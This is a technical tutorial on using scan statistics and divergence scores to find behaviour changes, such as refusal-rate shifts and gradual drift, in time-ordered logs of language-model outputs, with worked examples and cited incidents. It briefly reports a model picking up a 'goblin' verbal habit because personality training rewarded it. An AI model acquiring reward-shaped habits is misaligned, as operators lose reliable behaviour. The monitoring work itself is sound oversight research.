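# Scan statistics for finding behaviour changes in logged model outputs

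## Behaviour changes in a log and the monitors that look for them

A scan statistic finds the stretch of a data series that differs most from the rest. The analyst scores every candidate stretch, keeps the highest score, and works out how often chance alone would produce a maximum that large. Health departments use scan statistics to find disease outbreaks in case counts. The operator of a large language model can log its answers in order of time and use the same method to look for a stretch in which the model refused more requests than usual, wrote worse code or picked up an odd turn of phrase. Simpler monitors also look for such changes, and whether a scan finds anything they miss depends a good deal on which monitor it is compared with.

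*Scan Statistics* (Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein, 2009) traces the method to April 1961, when a research group working under a Navy contract heard a talk on two unsolved problems in probability. Joseph Naus, a Harvard graduate student in the group, took up the one about clusters, wrote his 1963 thesis on it and published his first paper in 1965. He asked how likely it is, when N points fall at random on a line, that some interval of width w, slid along the line, covers at least k of them. The alternative was a fixed grid, which cuts the line into separate cells and counts the points in the fullest one. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Scan Statistic Under Uniformity* (Cressie, 1980) credits Naus with showing that the sliding count follows from a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without a cluster. *Multiple window and cluster size scan procedures*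 (Naus and Wallenstein) later covered a range of widths under one overall error level. The modern form owes most to the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and his 1997 paper. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) attributes its wide use in public health to his free software, SaTScan.

### From text to scores

A log is the time-ordered record of a model's outputs, or of numbers computed from those outputs or from the model's activations (the internal values a network computes while producing an answer). *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) represents each step of a log as a triple of the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from the user or a tool. Texts can't be averaged, so the operator reduces each triple to a score, which is a single number or label. Every monitor then works on the stream of scores.

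The simplest score is a flag that is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. A judge rating requires more setup. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a second language model grades each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and an on-call team gets a page when the mean falls. Token probabilities, which the model assigned to the word fragments it produced, give a rough measure of confidence. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the score can be a text's similarity to some reference text. Activations can also serve as scores, but only for someone with access to the model's internals. Xie would treat them as optional for that reason, and because they mean different things in different models.

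The choice of score limits what a monitor can find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a change in a few dimensions of behaviour that a single overall score would have missed. Ratings may also fall when the company behind the judge model updates it, even if the product has not changed. *Who Drifted* deals with this by having the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals, since only a change in the judge can shift those scores. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, stores the judge's identity in every record. It writes only one record per strategy per run, with a mean, a median and an alert rate, so the log does not show changes within a run.

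### Three shapes of change

A lasting jump is a sudden change to a new level that persists. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, although OpenAI had announced no update. By the paper's account, developers first reported the change on forums about 168 hours after it began, and no production alert fired. Counting errors does not help in such a case. The paper recommends tracking output length and similarity to earlier outputs.

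In a gradual drift, no single step stands out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that "crept in subtly". OpenAI's models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors because training for a "Nerdy" personality had rewarded them for it. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed further increases with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Because these increases came in steps, a log of the weeks around one launch would show what looks like a jump, and the change resembles a drift only over many months. The shape of a change therefore depends partly on how much time the log covers. *MOSS* describes a smoother case, in which scores are expected to decay very gradually as user behaviour and upstream data change.

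A temporary window is a behaviour change that later ends. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told its coding tool Claude Code to keep its answers short by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing text placed before every conversation. Coding quality suffered, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists two more windows that spring, from March 4 to April 7 and from March 26 to April 10. Each affected a different part of the traffic, and the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. In August and September 2025, three bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers and were also mistaken at first for ordinary variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a temporary window has closed, a test of the current model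 finds nothing wrong, and the evidence remains only in the log.

### A running example

An example log contains 10,000 answers, each with a refusal flag. The model refuses 2% of requests, except in answers 6,001 to 7,500, where it refuses 4%. The example assumes that the answers are independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Answers in real logs are often dependent because, as Xie points out, users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops.

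The whole log should then contain about 230 refusals, compared with 200 for an unchanged model. The standard deviation of that count is 14, so the excess is about two standard deviations, which is only suggestive. Within the changed stretch, the expected count is 60 compared with a normal 30, and the standard deviation is 5.4, so the excess is five and a half standard deviations. Anyone who knew where to look would find the change easily, but nobody knows which stretch to check.

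### Per-step monitors, running monitors and scans

Every monitor needs a baseline of data that counts as normal. This can be a separate reference sample or the part of the log outside the stretch being tested. A clean baseline is not always available. In the dialogues of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, performance declines from the first turn, so there is no earlier period to use as a reference.

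A per-step monitor compares each step's score with a threshold, without using earlier steps. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), for example, turns embedding similarities into a drift score for each prompt and raises an alert when the score drops below −0.032 or when the prompt comes too close to any of its negative reference texts. Factories have used the same logic for a century, usually with the threshold at three standard deviations from the mean. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, tested that rule on permanent shifts and found its sensitivity generally poor.

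A running monitor accumulates evidence from step to step. The best known is CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level. Another is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages all scores so far and gives recent ones the most weight. These two were the most sensitive in Quesenberry's comparison. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that such charts are more sensitive because they use all the earlier data, while a single-point chart uses only the latest.

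A scan assigns a score $\lambda_W$ to every window $W$, where a window is a run of consecutive steps. The scan statistic is the largest of these scores, $\lambda^* = \max_W \lambda_W$. A log of $n$ steps has $n(n+1)/2$ windows, so the running example has 50,005,000.

In principle, a per-step monitor can detect a change only if it pushes individual scores to values that are rare in normal operation. It cannot detect a rise in refusal rate from 2% to 4%, because the refusal flags are still the same zeros and ones. A running monitor can detect much smaller changes if they last. If a change ends before the running total crosses the threshold, the normal steps that follow reduce the total, and the alarm will probably never come. A scan evaluates each window separately from the steps around it, so in a finished log the normal steps after a change don't weaken the evidence for it. The highest-scoring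 window also gives an estimate of when the change began and stopped. However, a scan needs a higher threshold, because the highest score among fifty million windows in a perfectly normal log must rarely exceed it.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that a test detects a change that is present. The false alarm rate and power both depend on the threshold, and the running example shows how sharply they trade off.

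Suppose the operator cuts the log into 100 blocks of 100 answers and treats each block's refusal count as one step, so that a per-step monitor can use the refusal flags. This is the fixed grid from Naus's day. A normal block has two refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the alarm threshold under the three-standard-deviation rule is seven. The binomial distribution gives the following figures for that threshold and two stricter ones.

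| Alarm at | At least one false alarm in an unchanged log | Power against the 4% stretch | Average run length | Mean detection delay if the 4% rate persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 refusals | 33% | 82% | 24,600 answers | 940 answers |
| 8 refusals | 9% | 52% | 107,000 answers | 2,100 answers |
| 9 refusals | 2% | 25% | 528,000 answers | 5,300 answers |

The false-alarm column gives family-wise error rates, meaning the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests, here 100 blocks. At the lowest threshold, the chance of a false alarm in a single block is 0.4%, but it accumulates over the 100 blocks. Average run length is the expected number of steps before a monitor raises a false alarm, and detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm it causes. To bring the family-wise rate below the customary 5%, the operator has to wait for nine refusals. The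 power then falls to a quarter, and the mean delay rises to more than three times the length of the stretch.

These figures slightly overstate the monitor's performance, because they assume that the operator knows the normal rate to be exactly 2%. Allévius and Höhle examine the effect of estimating the baseline from a few earlier values, as in a simple outbreak detector that compares each day's count with the previous seven. With normally distributed data, the three-standard-deviation rule then gives false alarms on 1.55% of days, rather than the textbook 0.13%. The problem is worse with small counts, and the false-alarm rate reaches 9.5% in an example with baseline counts of one and two, much like the refusal counts here.

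*Who Drifted* tested a language-model monitoring procedure that raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and 16 of its 60 reported detections came before the change had happened. A test with 25% power would raise no alarm on three out of four changed logs, so a clean result means little without a statement of how large a change the test could have missed. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument* includes this statement whenever it finds no drift.

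### Looking back and looking live

Retrospective analysis tests whether a finished log contains a changed window, while live monitoring tests whether the model is changing now. Epidemiologists have long distinguished between the two. The National Cancer Institute's *SaTScan* page lists testing reported disease clusters and repeated surveillance for early detection as separate purposes, and SaTScan's bibliography dates the retrospective space-time scan to 1998 and the prospective one to 2001.

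A retrospective scan considers windows with every possible start and end. A live scan considers only windows that end at the newest answer because, as Allévius and Höhle explain, outbreaks that are already over are not of interest. At answer 10,000, it scores 10,000 windows instead of about fifty million. However, a live scan that has run from the beginning has by then scored all fifty million, each at the moment it closed. Each of those scores was another opportunity for a false alarm.

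Retrospective scans and live monitors also use different error measures. For a finished log, the family-wise error rate is the natural choice because the number of windows is known. A live monitor has no last step, and with a fixed threshold on scores like these it will eventually raise a false alarm, so its operator sets the threshold by the average run length. Detection delay matters only in live use, where it can make an alarm useless. An alarm that took five days would have been too late for the Claude Code instruction of April 16, though a retrospective scan could still help identify which sessions the instruction had affected.

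Live monitoring also has less data to work with. At answer 6,500 of the running example, 500 answers into the change, we would expect the model to have refused about 20 requests since answer 6,000, compared with the normal 10. That excess is 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 5.5 for an analyst who examines the whole changed stretch afterwards.

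## Scoring a window by its likelihood ratio

A scan has to score every window to find the changed stretch in the running example, and the scores must be comparable whether a window holds 50 answers or 5,000. The usual score is a likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the data assuming a change in that window divided by the likelihood assuming no change. Abolhassani and Prates (2021), in *An up-to-date review of scan statistics*, trace this version of the scan statistic to a 1995 paper by Kulldorff and Nagarwalla. ATSDR's *SaTScan Tutorials* (2025), a US government guide, teaches its use on cancer data.

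### Yes-or-no scores

The operator first chooses which windows to search. According to *Spatial scan statistics for matched case-control data*, each window usually covers at most half of the data. This limit leaves about 37.5 million of the running example's 50 million windows. Kulldorff, Huang and Konty (2009) justify the limit in *A scan statistic for continuous data based on the normal probability* by noting that if values are high in 80% of the data, the unusual part is really the other 20%, where they are low.

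For each window $W$, the operator counts the steps $n_W$ and the refusals $c_W$. The whole log has $n$ steps and $C$ refusals. These counts give a refusal rate inside the window, one outside it and one for the whole log:

$$\hat p = \frac{c_W}{n_W}, \qquad \hat q = \frac{C-c_W}{n-n_W}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{C}{n}$$

If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole series of flags is the product of the probabilities of the single flags. The operator works out this product twice, once with $\hat p$ inside the window and $\hat q$ outside, and once with $\hat r$ everywhere. The score is the logarithm of the first product divided by the second:

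$$\lambda_W = c_W\ln\frac{\hat p}{\hat r} + (n_W-c_W)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-\hat r} + (C-c_W)\ln\frac{\hat q}{\hat r} + (n-n_W-C+c_W)\ln\frac{1-\hat q}{1-\hat r}$$

The formula applies when $\hat p > \hat q$, and otherwise the score is zero. An operator who also wants to find unusually low refusal rates drops that condition. The first two terms equal the window's length times a divergence between its refusal rate and the overall rate, so the likelihood ratio and divergence versions of the scan are closely related.

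In the running example, the model refused 60 of the 1,500 requests inside the changed stretch (4%) and 170 of the 8,500 outside it (2%). The overall rate is 2.3%, and the score is

$$60\ln\frac{0.04}{0.023} + 1440\ln\frac{0.96}{0.977} + 170\ln\frac{0.02}{0.023} + 8330\ln\frac{0.98}{0.977} \approx 33.20 - 25.28 - 23.76 + 25.54 \approx 9.7$$

The likelihood ratio is $e^{9.7}$, so the flags are about 16,000 times more probable with two refusal rates than with one. This slightly overstates the evidence for a change, because the two rates are the ones that fit these data best. A model with two fitted rates always fits at least as well as a model with one, even if nothing changed.

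The formula also works on data without locations. *Temporal Study of Salmonella enterica Serovars Isolated from Environmental Samples from Ontario* applies it to a dated series of laboratory samples, each positive or negative for a given strain. The formula compares the proportion of positives inside each period with the proportion outside, just as it would for refusal flags.

### Counts and continuous scores

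Some logs hold counts, such as refusals per hour. Let $\mu_W$ be the number of refusals that would fall in the window if the whole log had a single rate. Busy hours can get a larger share of the expected total than quiet ones. With Poisson-distributed counts, the score takes the form given in *Nonparametric intensity bounds for the delineation of spatial clusters*:

$$\lambda_W = c_W\ln\frac{c_W}{\mu_W} + (C-c_W)\ln\frac{C-c_W}{C-\mu_W}$$

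The window in the running example holds 15% of the answers, so $\mu_W$ is 34.5 and the score is 9.4. This score is close to the 9.7 for flags because refusals are rare. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, but real counts often vary more than that. *Detection of Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Clusters* (Neill, 2006) usually switches to a normal distribution in such cases because the alternatives are harder to compute.

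Toxicity ratings and activation values are continuous. For these, Kulldorff, Huang and Konty assume normally distributed scores with one mean inside the window, another outside it, and the same variance in both. Let $\hat\sigma^2$ be the variance around the overall mean and $\hat\sigma_W^2$ the variance that remains after the window gets its own mean. The log likelihood ratio then simplifies to

$$\lambda_W = \frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat\sigma_W^2}$$

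The highest-scoring window is therefore the one that explains the most variance, even if it explains very little. Kulldorff and colleagues scanned the weights of 108,924 babies born in New York City in 2004 and found an area of Brooklyn and Queens where babies weighed 60 grams less on average than elsewhere. The standard deviation of the weights was 545 grams, so a per-step monitor would not have detected the difference. Giving the area its own mean reduced the variance by only 0.23%, from 297,250 to 296,564. But the area had 27,772 births, and its score was 125.8. A small, steady decline in a judge's ratings would be the same kind of signal.

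### From one window to the best of fifty million

Suppose the operator had chosen answers 6,001 to 7,500 in advance, perhaps because a new system prompt was active then. If the 230 refusals were scattered at random over the log, at least 60 would land in that window about once in 140,000 logs, so this would be very strong evidence of a change. But a scan selects the window because its score is the highest, so the operator has to compare its score of 9.7 with the highest scores in logs where nothing changed.

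Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010) point out in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* that, except in the simplest cases, there is no known formula for the distribution of those maxima. Analysts therefore simulate 999 logs without a change, scan each one exactly as they scanned the real log, and record its maximum. If the real maximum is the $r$-th highest of the 1,000, the p-value is $r/1000$. Abrams and colleagues explain the logic with 19 simulated logs. If nothing changed in the real log, it is one of 20 produced in the same way, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest maximum.

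A simple way to make an artificial log is to shuffle the real one. Kulldorff and colleagues do this with the birth weights, which keeps the false-alarm rate correct even if the weights are not normally distributed. Shuffling assumes that the entries in a log with no behaviour change are in random order, which is often untrue of real logs.

On Staten Island, the scan found an area where babies also weighed 60 grams less, but it had only 617 births and a score of 3.6. The standard approximation would give that score a p-value of about 0.007 if the area had been chosen in advance, but the p-value was 0.90 after accounting for the search.

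The running example has the same problem, mostly because of its shortest windows. Three refusals in a row score 11.3, which is more than the whole changed stretch scores, and four refusals within seven answers score 10.4. When 230 refusals are shuffled among 10,000 answers, about 11% of the shuffled copies contain three in a row somewhere. A log whose best window scored 9.7 would therefore have a p-value above 0.11, and a plain scan of all 50 million windows would not detect a change at the usual 5% level.

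The operator can avoid much of this penalty by not searching windows that are too short to matter. If windows may start and end only at multiples of 100 answers, 5,050 remain. Even multiplying 1 in 140,000 by the number of windows gives a false-alarm chance of only 3.6%, so the changed stretch is significant again. The example is favourable because the stretch happens to start and end exactly on these boundaries. A size-adjusted scan, which sets a different threshold for each window length, can still search short windows and use finer boundaries.

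Scanning one real log and 999 shuffled ones requires computing 50 billion scores. Each score takes little computation because it depends only on totals, and running totals give the count in any window by one subtraction. With 999 shuffled logs, the p-value can't fall below 0.001, and smaller p-values need more simulations. An operator who scans once a day and wants about one false alarm in ten years needs a p-value below roughly 0.0003. Abrams and colleagues fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, to the 999 simulated values and read the small p-values from its tail. The fitted curve gave nearly the right false-alarm rate when checked against 100 million simulations.

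A significant window locates a change only approximately. Kulldorff and colleagues simulated sets of 600 births in which birth weights were 10% lower in an area that held a tenth of the births. The scan detected the change in 66% of the simulations. On average, the window it reported contained 70% of the births in the affected area, and 26% of the births in the window came from outside that area. The detection rate rose to 96% when the area held a fifth of all births and fell to 34% when it held a twentieth.

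### Comparing the window with a forecast

All the formulas so far compare the window with the rest of the same data. This is Kulldorff's comparison, and it needs no outside knowledge of what is normal. The alternative is to predict the normal level from earlier data and compare the window with the prediction. Neill's 2006 thesis calls this the expectation-based approach. If the forecast for the window is $b_W$ refusals, the score for Poisson counts is

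$$\lambda_W = c_W\ln\frac{c_W}{b_W} + b_W - c_W$$

when $c_W$ exceeds $b_W$, and zero otherwise. The data outside the window drop out, since both hypotheses assign them the same probability. For refusal flags with a forecast rate $p_0$, the same reasoning leaves the first two terms of the earlier formula, with $p_0$ in place of $\hat r$. For continuous scores with a known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an average of $\bar x_W$ inside the window, the score is $n_W(\bar x_W-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, or half the square of the familiar z-score.

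With a forecast of 2%, the changed stretch scores 11.6 as a count and 11.9 as flags, about two points more than before. The scores are higher because the forecast provides the normal rate in advance. Kulldorff's version has to estimate that rate from the log, where the changed stretch raises the overall rate to 2.3%.

The advantage disappears if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the normal rate is really 2.3%, the operator's forecast is 2%, and the model never changes. The window that covers the entire log then scores about 2.2 if the log has 10,000 answers, which is harmless, but about 22 if it has 100,000, which causes a false alarm. Kulldorff's version avoids this problem because it only compares one part of the log with another. Neill recommends it when the operator has only relative information, or too little history to estimate overall trends.

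Kulldorff's version fails in a different way when part of the data is unusually low. Suppose half of the running example's log came from an automated test that sent only harmless prompts, and the model refused none of them but refused its normal 2% in the other half. The normal half then scores about 70, and a scan for high rates reports it as having excess refusals. Compared with the 2% forecast, it scores zero. The thesis describes the same effect in drugstore data, where a holiday lowers sales in some places and ordinary sales elsewhere set off an alarm.

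Both versions assume that observations are independent and that a change multiplies the rate by the same factor throughout the window. In a long enough log, even a 1% rise becomes significant, so both will also flag trivial changes. Neill's thresholded scan addresses this by looking only for rises above a minimum size. If the operator requires a rise of more than 20%, the Poisson score of the changed stretch falls from 9.4 to 5.3, so the evidence for a rise that large is a good deal weaker than the evidence for some rise.

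### Twelve variants on injected outbreaks

Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, tested both approaches on health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One dataset recorded emergency visits for respiratory complaints, and the other three recorded sales of thermometers, cough and cold medicine, and fever medicine. He combined three statistics (Kulldorff's, the expectation-based Poisson and the expectation-based Gaussian) with four ways of forecasting normal counts to make twelve methods.

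Neill injected 12,000 artificial outbreaks into these real data, each growing steadily over a week. Small outbreaks affected up to 10 zip codes, and large ones affected every zip code in the county. He allowed each method one false alarm a month and set the thresholds from the original data, because simulated thresholds produced far too many false alarms on the three sales datasets. The table gives his results for the simplest forecast, an average of the previous 28 days.

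| Dataset | Large outbreaks detected, Kulldorff | Large outbreaks detected, forecast (Poisson) | Days to detect a small outbreak, Kulldorff | Days to detect a small outbreak, forecast (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 35% | 100% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Thermometers | 13% | 99.5% | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Cough and cold medicine | 15% | 88% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Fever medicine | 11% | 99% | 3.0 | 3.9 |

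The difference is enormous for large outbreaks. Kulldorff's statistic detected small outbreaks sooner on the two medicine datasets, which have high daily counts. Seasonal trends accounted for part of its lead on cough and cold medicine, and correcting the forecast for them cut the Poisson version's delay from 4.1 days to 2.8. The Gaussian version was mostly slower than the Poisson version, although Neill had expected it to do better where counts were high and variable.

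The main test searched only rectangles up to half the county's width and height, so no window could cover a county-wide outbreak. In a second experiment, Neill searched circles of every size and measured how many extra cases each method needed to detect an outbreak. Kulldorff's statistic still lost power once an outbreak covered more than a third of the zip codes in the low-count datasets, or more than two thirds in the high-count ones, so the size limit does not explain the failure. In his description of SaTScan, Kulldorff warns against using it for outbreaks that affect more than half of the population. Neill found that health departments nevertheless often used it to monitor single counties, sometimes as their only automated tool.

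### When a drift fills most of the log

Neill scanned maps for outbreaks, one day at a time. His result should also apply to a log, because the formulas are the same whether a window is an area or a period. Kulldorff's version takes its baseline from the data outside the window and compares the window with a single rate for all the data. When a change covers most of the data, it also raises that single rate and leaves little unchanged data for comparison, a problem called baseline contamination. The 2006 thesis gives the example of a 20% rise over half of the area, which the scan has to distinguish from a 10% rise everywhere.

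The table shows how soon this matters in the running example. It gives the score of the whole changed stretch as the stretch gets longer, with the refusal rates held at 2% and 4%.

| Share of the log at 4% | Score against the rest of the log | Score against a forecast of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 85% | 8.3 | 67.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 79.3 |

The result in the third row is worse under the usual cap on window size, which prevents any window from covering more than half of the log. A window of 5,000 answers inside the changed stretch scores only about 1.3. A scan that also looks for low rates can still find the boundary, because it flags the 1,500 unchanged answers as having an unusually low rate, with a score of 8.3. The operator then has to work out from the order of events that the low rate was the normal one.

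A gradual drift over the whole log is even harder to detect. If the refusal rate climbs steadily from 2% at the first answer to 4% at the last, the best split for Kulldorff's version is at the midpoint, with 2.5% before and 3.5% after. The second half scores about 4.3, which is less than the score of about 7 for two refusals in a row, and such pairs occur several times by chance in a log like this. If the baseline is instead a fixed forecast of 2%, the last two thirds of the log score about 25.

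The forecast has to come from before the drift, though. Neill's 28-day average moves with the data, and he warns that outbreak cases can contaminate a forecast based on recent counts. If the operator of the drifting model predicted each answer from the previous 1,000, the forecast would trail the true refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the drift would again be almost undetectable.

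## Scoring a window by its divergence from the rest

Each likelihood ratio so far tests for a change in one number, such as a refusal rate or an average rating. But a model's behaviour can change while its averages stay the same. A judge's ratings might become more erratic, for example, or long answers might start to get worse ratings than short ones. A divergence measures how far apart two whole distributions are, so a scan that scores windows by divergence can also detect changes like these. One such method is Maximally Divergent Intervals (MDI), which a group based at the University of Jena developed mainly for climate data and other scientific measurements. *Maximally Divergent Intervals for Anomaly Detection* (Rodner, Barz and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, and *Detecting Regions of Maximal Divergence for Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection* (Barz, Rodner and colleagues, 2018)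 corrected a bias in its scores.

### How the method works

The operator first sets a minimum and a maximum window length. For every window $I$ within those limits, MDI fits one probability distribution, $p_I$, to the scores inside the window and another, $p_\Omega$, to all the scores outside it. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$D(p_I\,\|\,p_\Omega) = \sum_x p_I(x)\,\ln\frac{p_I(x)}{p_\Omega(x)}$$

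For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the distribution outside the window fits the window's scores less well.

MDI then ranks the windows, keeps the highest-scoring one, discards every window that overlaps it, and repeats until it has as many as the operator asked for. Without the discarding, the top windows would be near-copies of one window, each shifted by a step or two. MDI returns its top windows even if nothing in the log has changed, so the operator still needs a threshold.

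Barz and colleagues tried two models for continuous scores. Kernel density estimation draws a smooth curve through the data, while the Gaussian model assumes a normal distribution. With one normally distributed score per step, the divergence has an exact formula:

$$D(p_I\,\|\,p_\Omega) = \frac12\left(\frac{(\mu_I-\mu_\Omega)^2}{\sigma_\Omega^2} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_\Omega^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_\Omega^2}\right)$$

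The first term measures the shift in the mean, and the others measure the change in spread. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation is 20% higher inside the window, the divergence is 0.038. With several scores per step, the means become vectors and the variances become covariance matrices, so the divergence also measures changes in how the scores vary together.

Both models treat the steps as independent, but in real series they rarely are. MDI therefore uses time-delay embedding, which adds copies of a few earlier steps to each step so that the distribution captures the correlation between successive steps. This would let the method detect refusals starting to come in runs, even if their overall rate stayed the same.

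### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric, and for a scan the window's distribution has to come first. In the reverse direction, the Gaussian formula divides by the window's variance. A few scores in a row will sometimes be nearly equal by chance, which makes the variance close to zero and the divergence enormous. When Barz and colleagues tried this direction, the top windows all had the minimum length and very little variance, with divergences around 100 times higher than in the other direction. Averaging the two directions does not help, because the reversed term is so much larger than the other.

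For refusal flags, the reversed divergence is infinite for any window without a refusal, because refusals occur outside the window but have zero probability under the window's own distribution. At a 2% refusal rate, 82% of ten-answer windows contain no refusals.

Cross-entropy, a related score, measures only how surprising the window's data are under the outside distribution, so a window does not score higher merely because its data vary unusually little. In a traffic video where cars passed for much of the time, KL divergence picked out about ten seconds of empty street, whereas cross-entropy picked out two stretches with more cars than usual. In a log, KL divergence would give a high score to a period in which the judge gave the same rating every time, but cross-entropy might not.

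### Why short windows score too high

Even in the right direction, KL divergence favours short windows. Suppose nothing has changed and the scores are independent with a variance of 1, which the operator knows. The divergence of a window of $m$ steps in a log of $n$ steps is then half the squared difference between the two averages. The average inside the window varies by chance with variance $1/m$, and the average outside with variance $1/(n-m)$. The expected divergence is therefore

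$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac12\left(\frac1m + \frac1{n-m}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2m}$$

when the window is a small part of the log. In a log of 10,000 answers, a ten-answer window would score 0.05 on average and a window of 1,500 answers only 0.0004, although neither contains a change. Barz and colleagues found that, as a result, the raw score breaks up one long anomaly into several adjacent windows of the minimum length.

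Multiplying the divergence by $2m$ corrects for the length of the window. An unchanged window then scores about 1 on average at every length, or about $d$ if each step has $d$ scores. Its corrected score also follows a chi-squared distribution, the usual reference distribution for such tests, at every length. If the variances also have to be estimated, the average is higher but still does not depend on length.

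The table shows the effect on four windows from the running example. It uses a refusal rate of 2% outside each window, which is exact for the changed stretch and close for the others.

| Window | Raw KL divergence | Multiplied by $2m$ |
|---|---|---|
| A single refusal | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 refusals in 10 answers | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 3 refusals in a row | 3.9 | 23.5 |
| The changed stretch, 60 refusals in 1,500 answers | 0.008 | 23.8 |

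The raw score ranks each individual refusal far above the changed stretch. Requiring windows of at least ten answers would not solve the problem. A log with a steady 2% refusal rate contains about 160 ten-answer windows with two or more refusals, many of them overlapping, and each would outrank the changed stretch. After the correction, the changed stretch scores four times as high as a typical one of these windows.

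Three refusals in a row still score almost as high as the changed stretch. The correction equalises the average score across window lengths but not the highest score, because a log contains far more separate short windows than long ones. Size-adjusted thresholds address this. The chi-squared cut-off of 3.84, which gives 5% false alarms for a single window, is too low for the whole scan, since all 160 windows of three refusals exceed it.

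The correction is also slightly too large for windows that cover much of the log. Multiplying the exact expectation by $2m$ gives $n/(n-m)$, which is 1.2 for a window as long as the changed stretch and 2 for one that covers half the log. Multiplying by $2m(n-m)/n$ instead would give exactly 1.

Dependence between steps can cause a larger error. Stoop, Duijm and colleagues applied MDI to 70 years of hourly estimates of European wind and solar power in *Detection of critical events in renewable energy production time series* (2022), using windows of two to ten days. With the corrected score, nearly all of the top twenty windows lasted more than nine days. They had not expected this, because the score was designed not to favour any window length. A likely reason is that successive hours resemble each other, while the factor $2m$ assumes $m$ independent observations. If successive scores have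 a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the average score when there is no change rises from 1 for a single step to nearly 3 for a long window.

### The link to the likelihood ratio

The corrected divergence is a kind of likelihood ratio. For refusal flags, it is exactly twice the log likelihood ratio that compares a window with a forecast, when the forecast is the refusal rate outside the window. The changed stretch scored 11.9 against a forecast of 2%, and twice that is 23.8.

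Kulldorff's version corresponds to a different divergence. The derivation uses the entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. Suppose a window has $m$ labels, and a fraction $\hat p(x)$ of them are of type $x$. The best-fitting distribution gives each label of that type a log probability of $\ln \hat p(x)$, so the log likelihood of the whole window is $-mH(\hat p)$. In the same way, the log likelihood is $-(n-m)H(\hat q)$ for the rest of the log and $-nH(\hat r)$ for the entire log under a single distribution. The log likelihood ratio is the difference between using two distributions and using one:

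$$\lambda_W = n\left[H(\hat r) - \frac{m}{n}H(\hat p) - \frac{n-m}{n}H(\hat q)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, weighted by length, which measures how far the two parts are, on average, from the distribution of the combined data. Twice the log likelihood ratio is therefore $2n$ times this divergence. Li, in *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process*, states this identity for a DNA sequence cut into two pieces. The identity also holds for a window in the middle of a log, because the likelihood of independent labels does not depend on their order.

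The weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence for the changed stretch is 0.00097. Multiplying it by 20,000 gives 19.4, which is twice the log likelihood ratio of 9.7. The corrected KL score is higher, at 23.8, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the outside rate. With the more exact factor of $2m(n-m)/n$, the score falls to 20.2, close to 19.4.

Barz and colleagues also tested a Jensen-Shannon divergence. Of all the measures, it did worst with the Gaussian model, for which it has no exact formula, and best with kernel density estimation. But they weighted the two distributions equally regardless of length, so their result does not apply to the likelihood ratio.

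The Poisson version of Kulldorff's score is a divergence too. *The Hunting of the Bump* describes it as the KL divergence between two distributions with two outcomes each. The changed stretch holds 26% of the refusals but only 15% of the answers, and the divergence between a 26–74 split and a 15–85 split is 0.041. Multiplying this by the 230 refusals gives the Poisson score of 9.4.

*Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences* (2009) extends the identity to sequences in which each label depends on the ones before it. The scan then compares the window's label distribution with that of the rest separately for each recent history, for example using one refusal rate after a refusal and another after a normal answer. An operator could use this version if one refusal made the next more likely, but it requires estimating more rates from the same data.

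### Tests against per-step methods

Rodner and colleagues compared MDI with two per-step methods on artificial series of 250 steps, each with a changed interval covering 5% to 20% of its length. One per-step method scored each step by its distance from the overall mean (Hotelling's $T^2$), and the other by how rare its value was under a density estimate. The researchers then joined neighbouring high-scoring steps into intervals. The table gives each method's average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks the correct intervals first. An interval counted as correct if its overlap with the true interval was more than half of their union.

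| Change | Per-step, Hotelling | Per-step, density | MDI, density | MDI, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong mean shift (3 to 4 units) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
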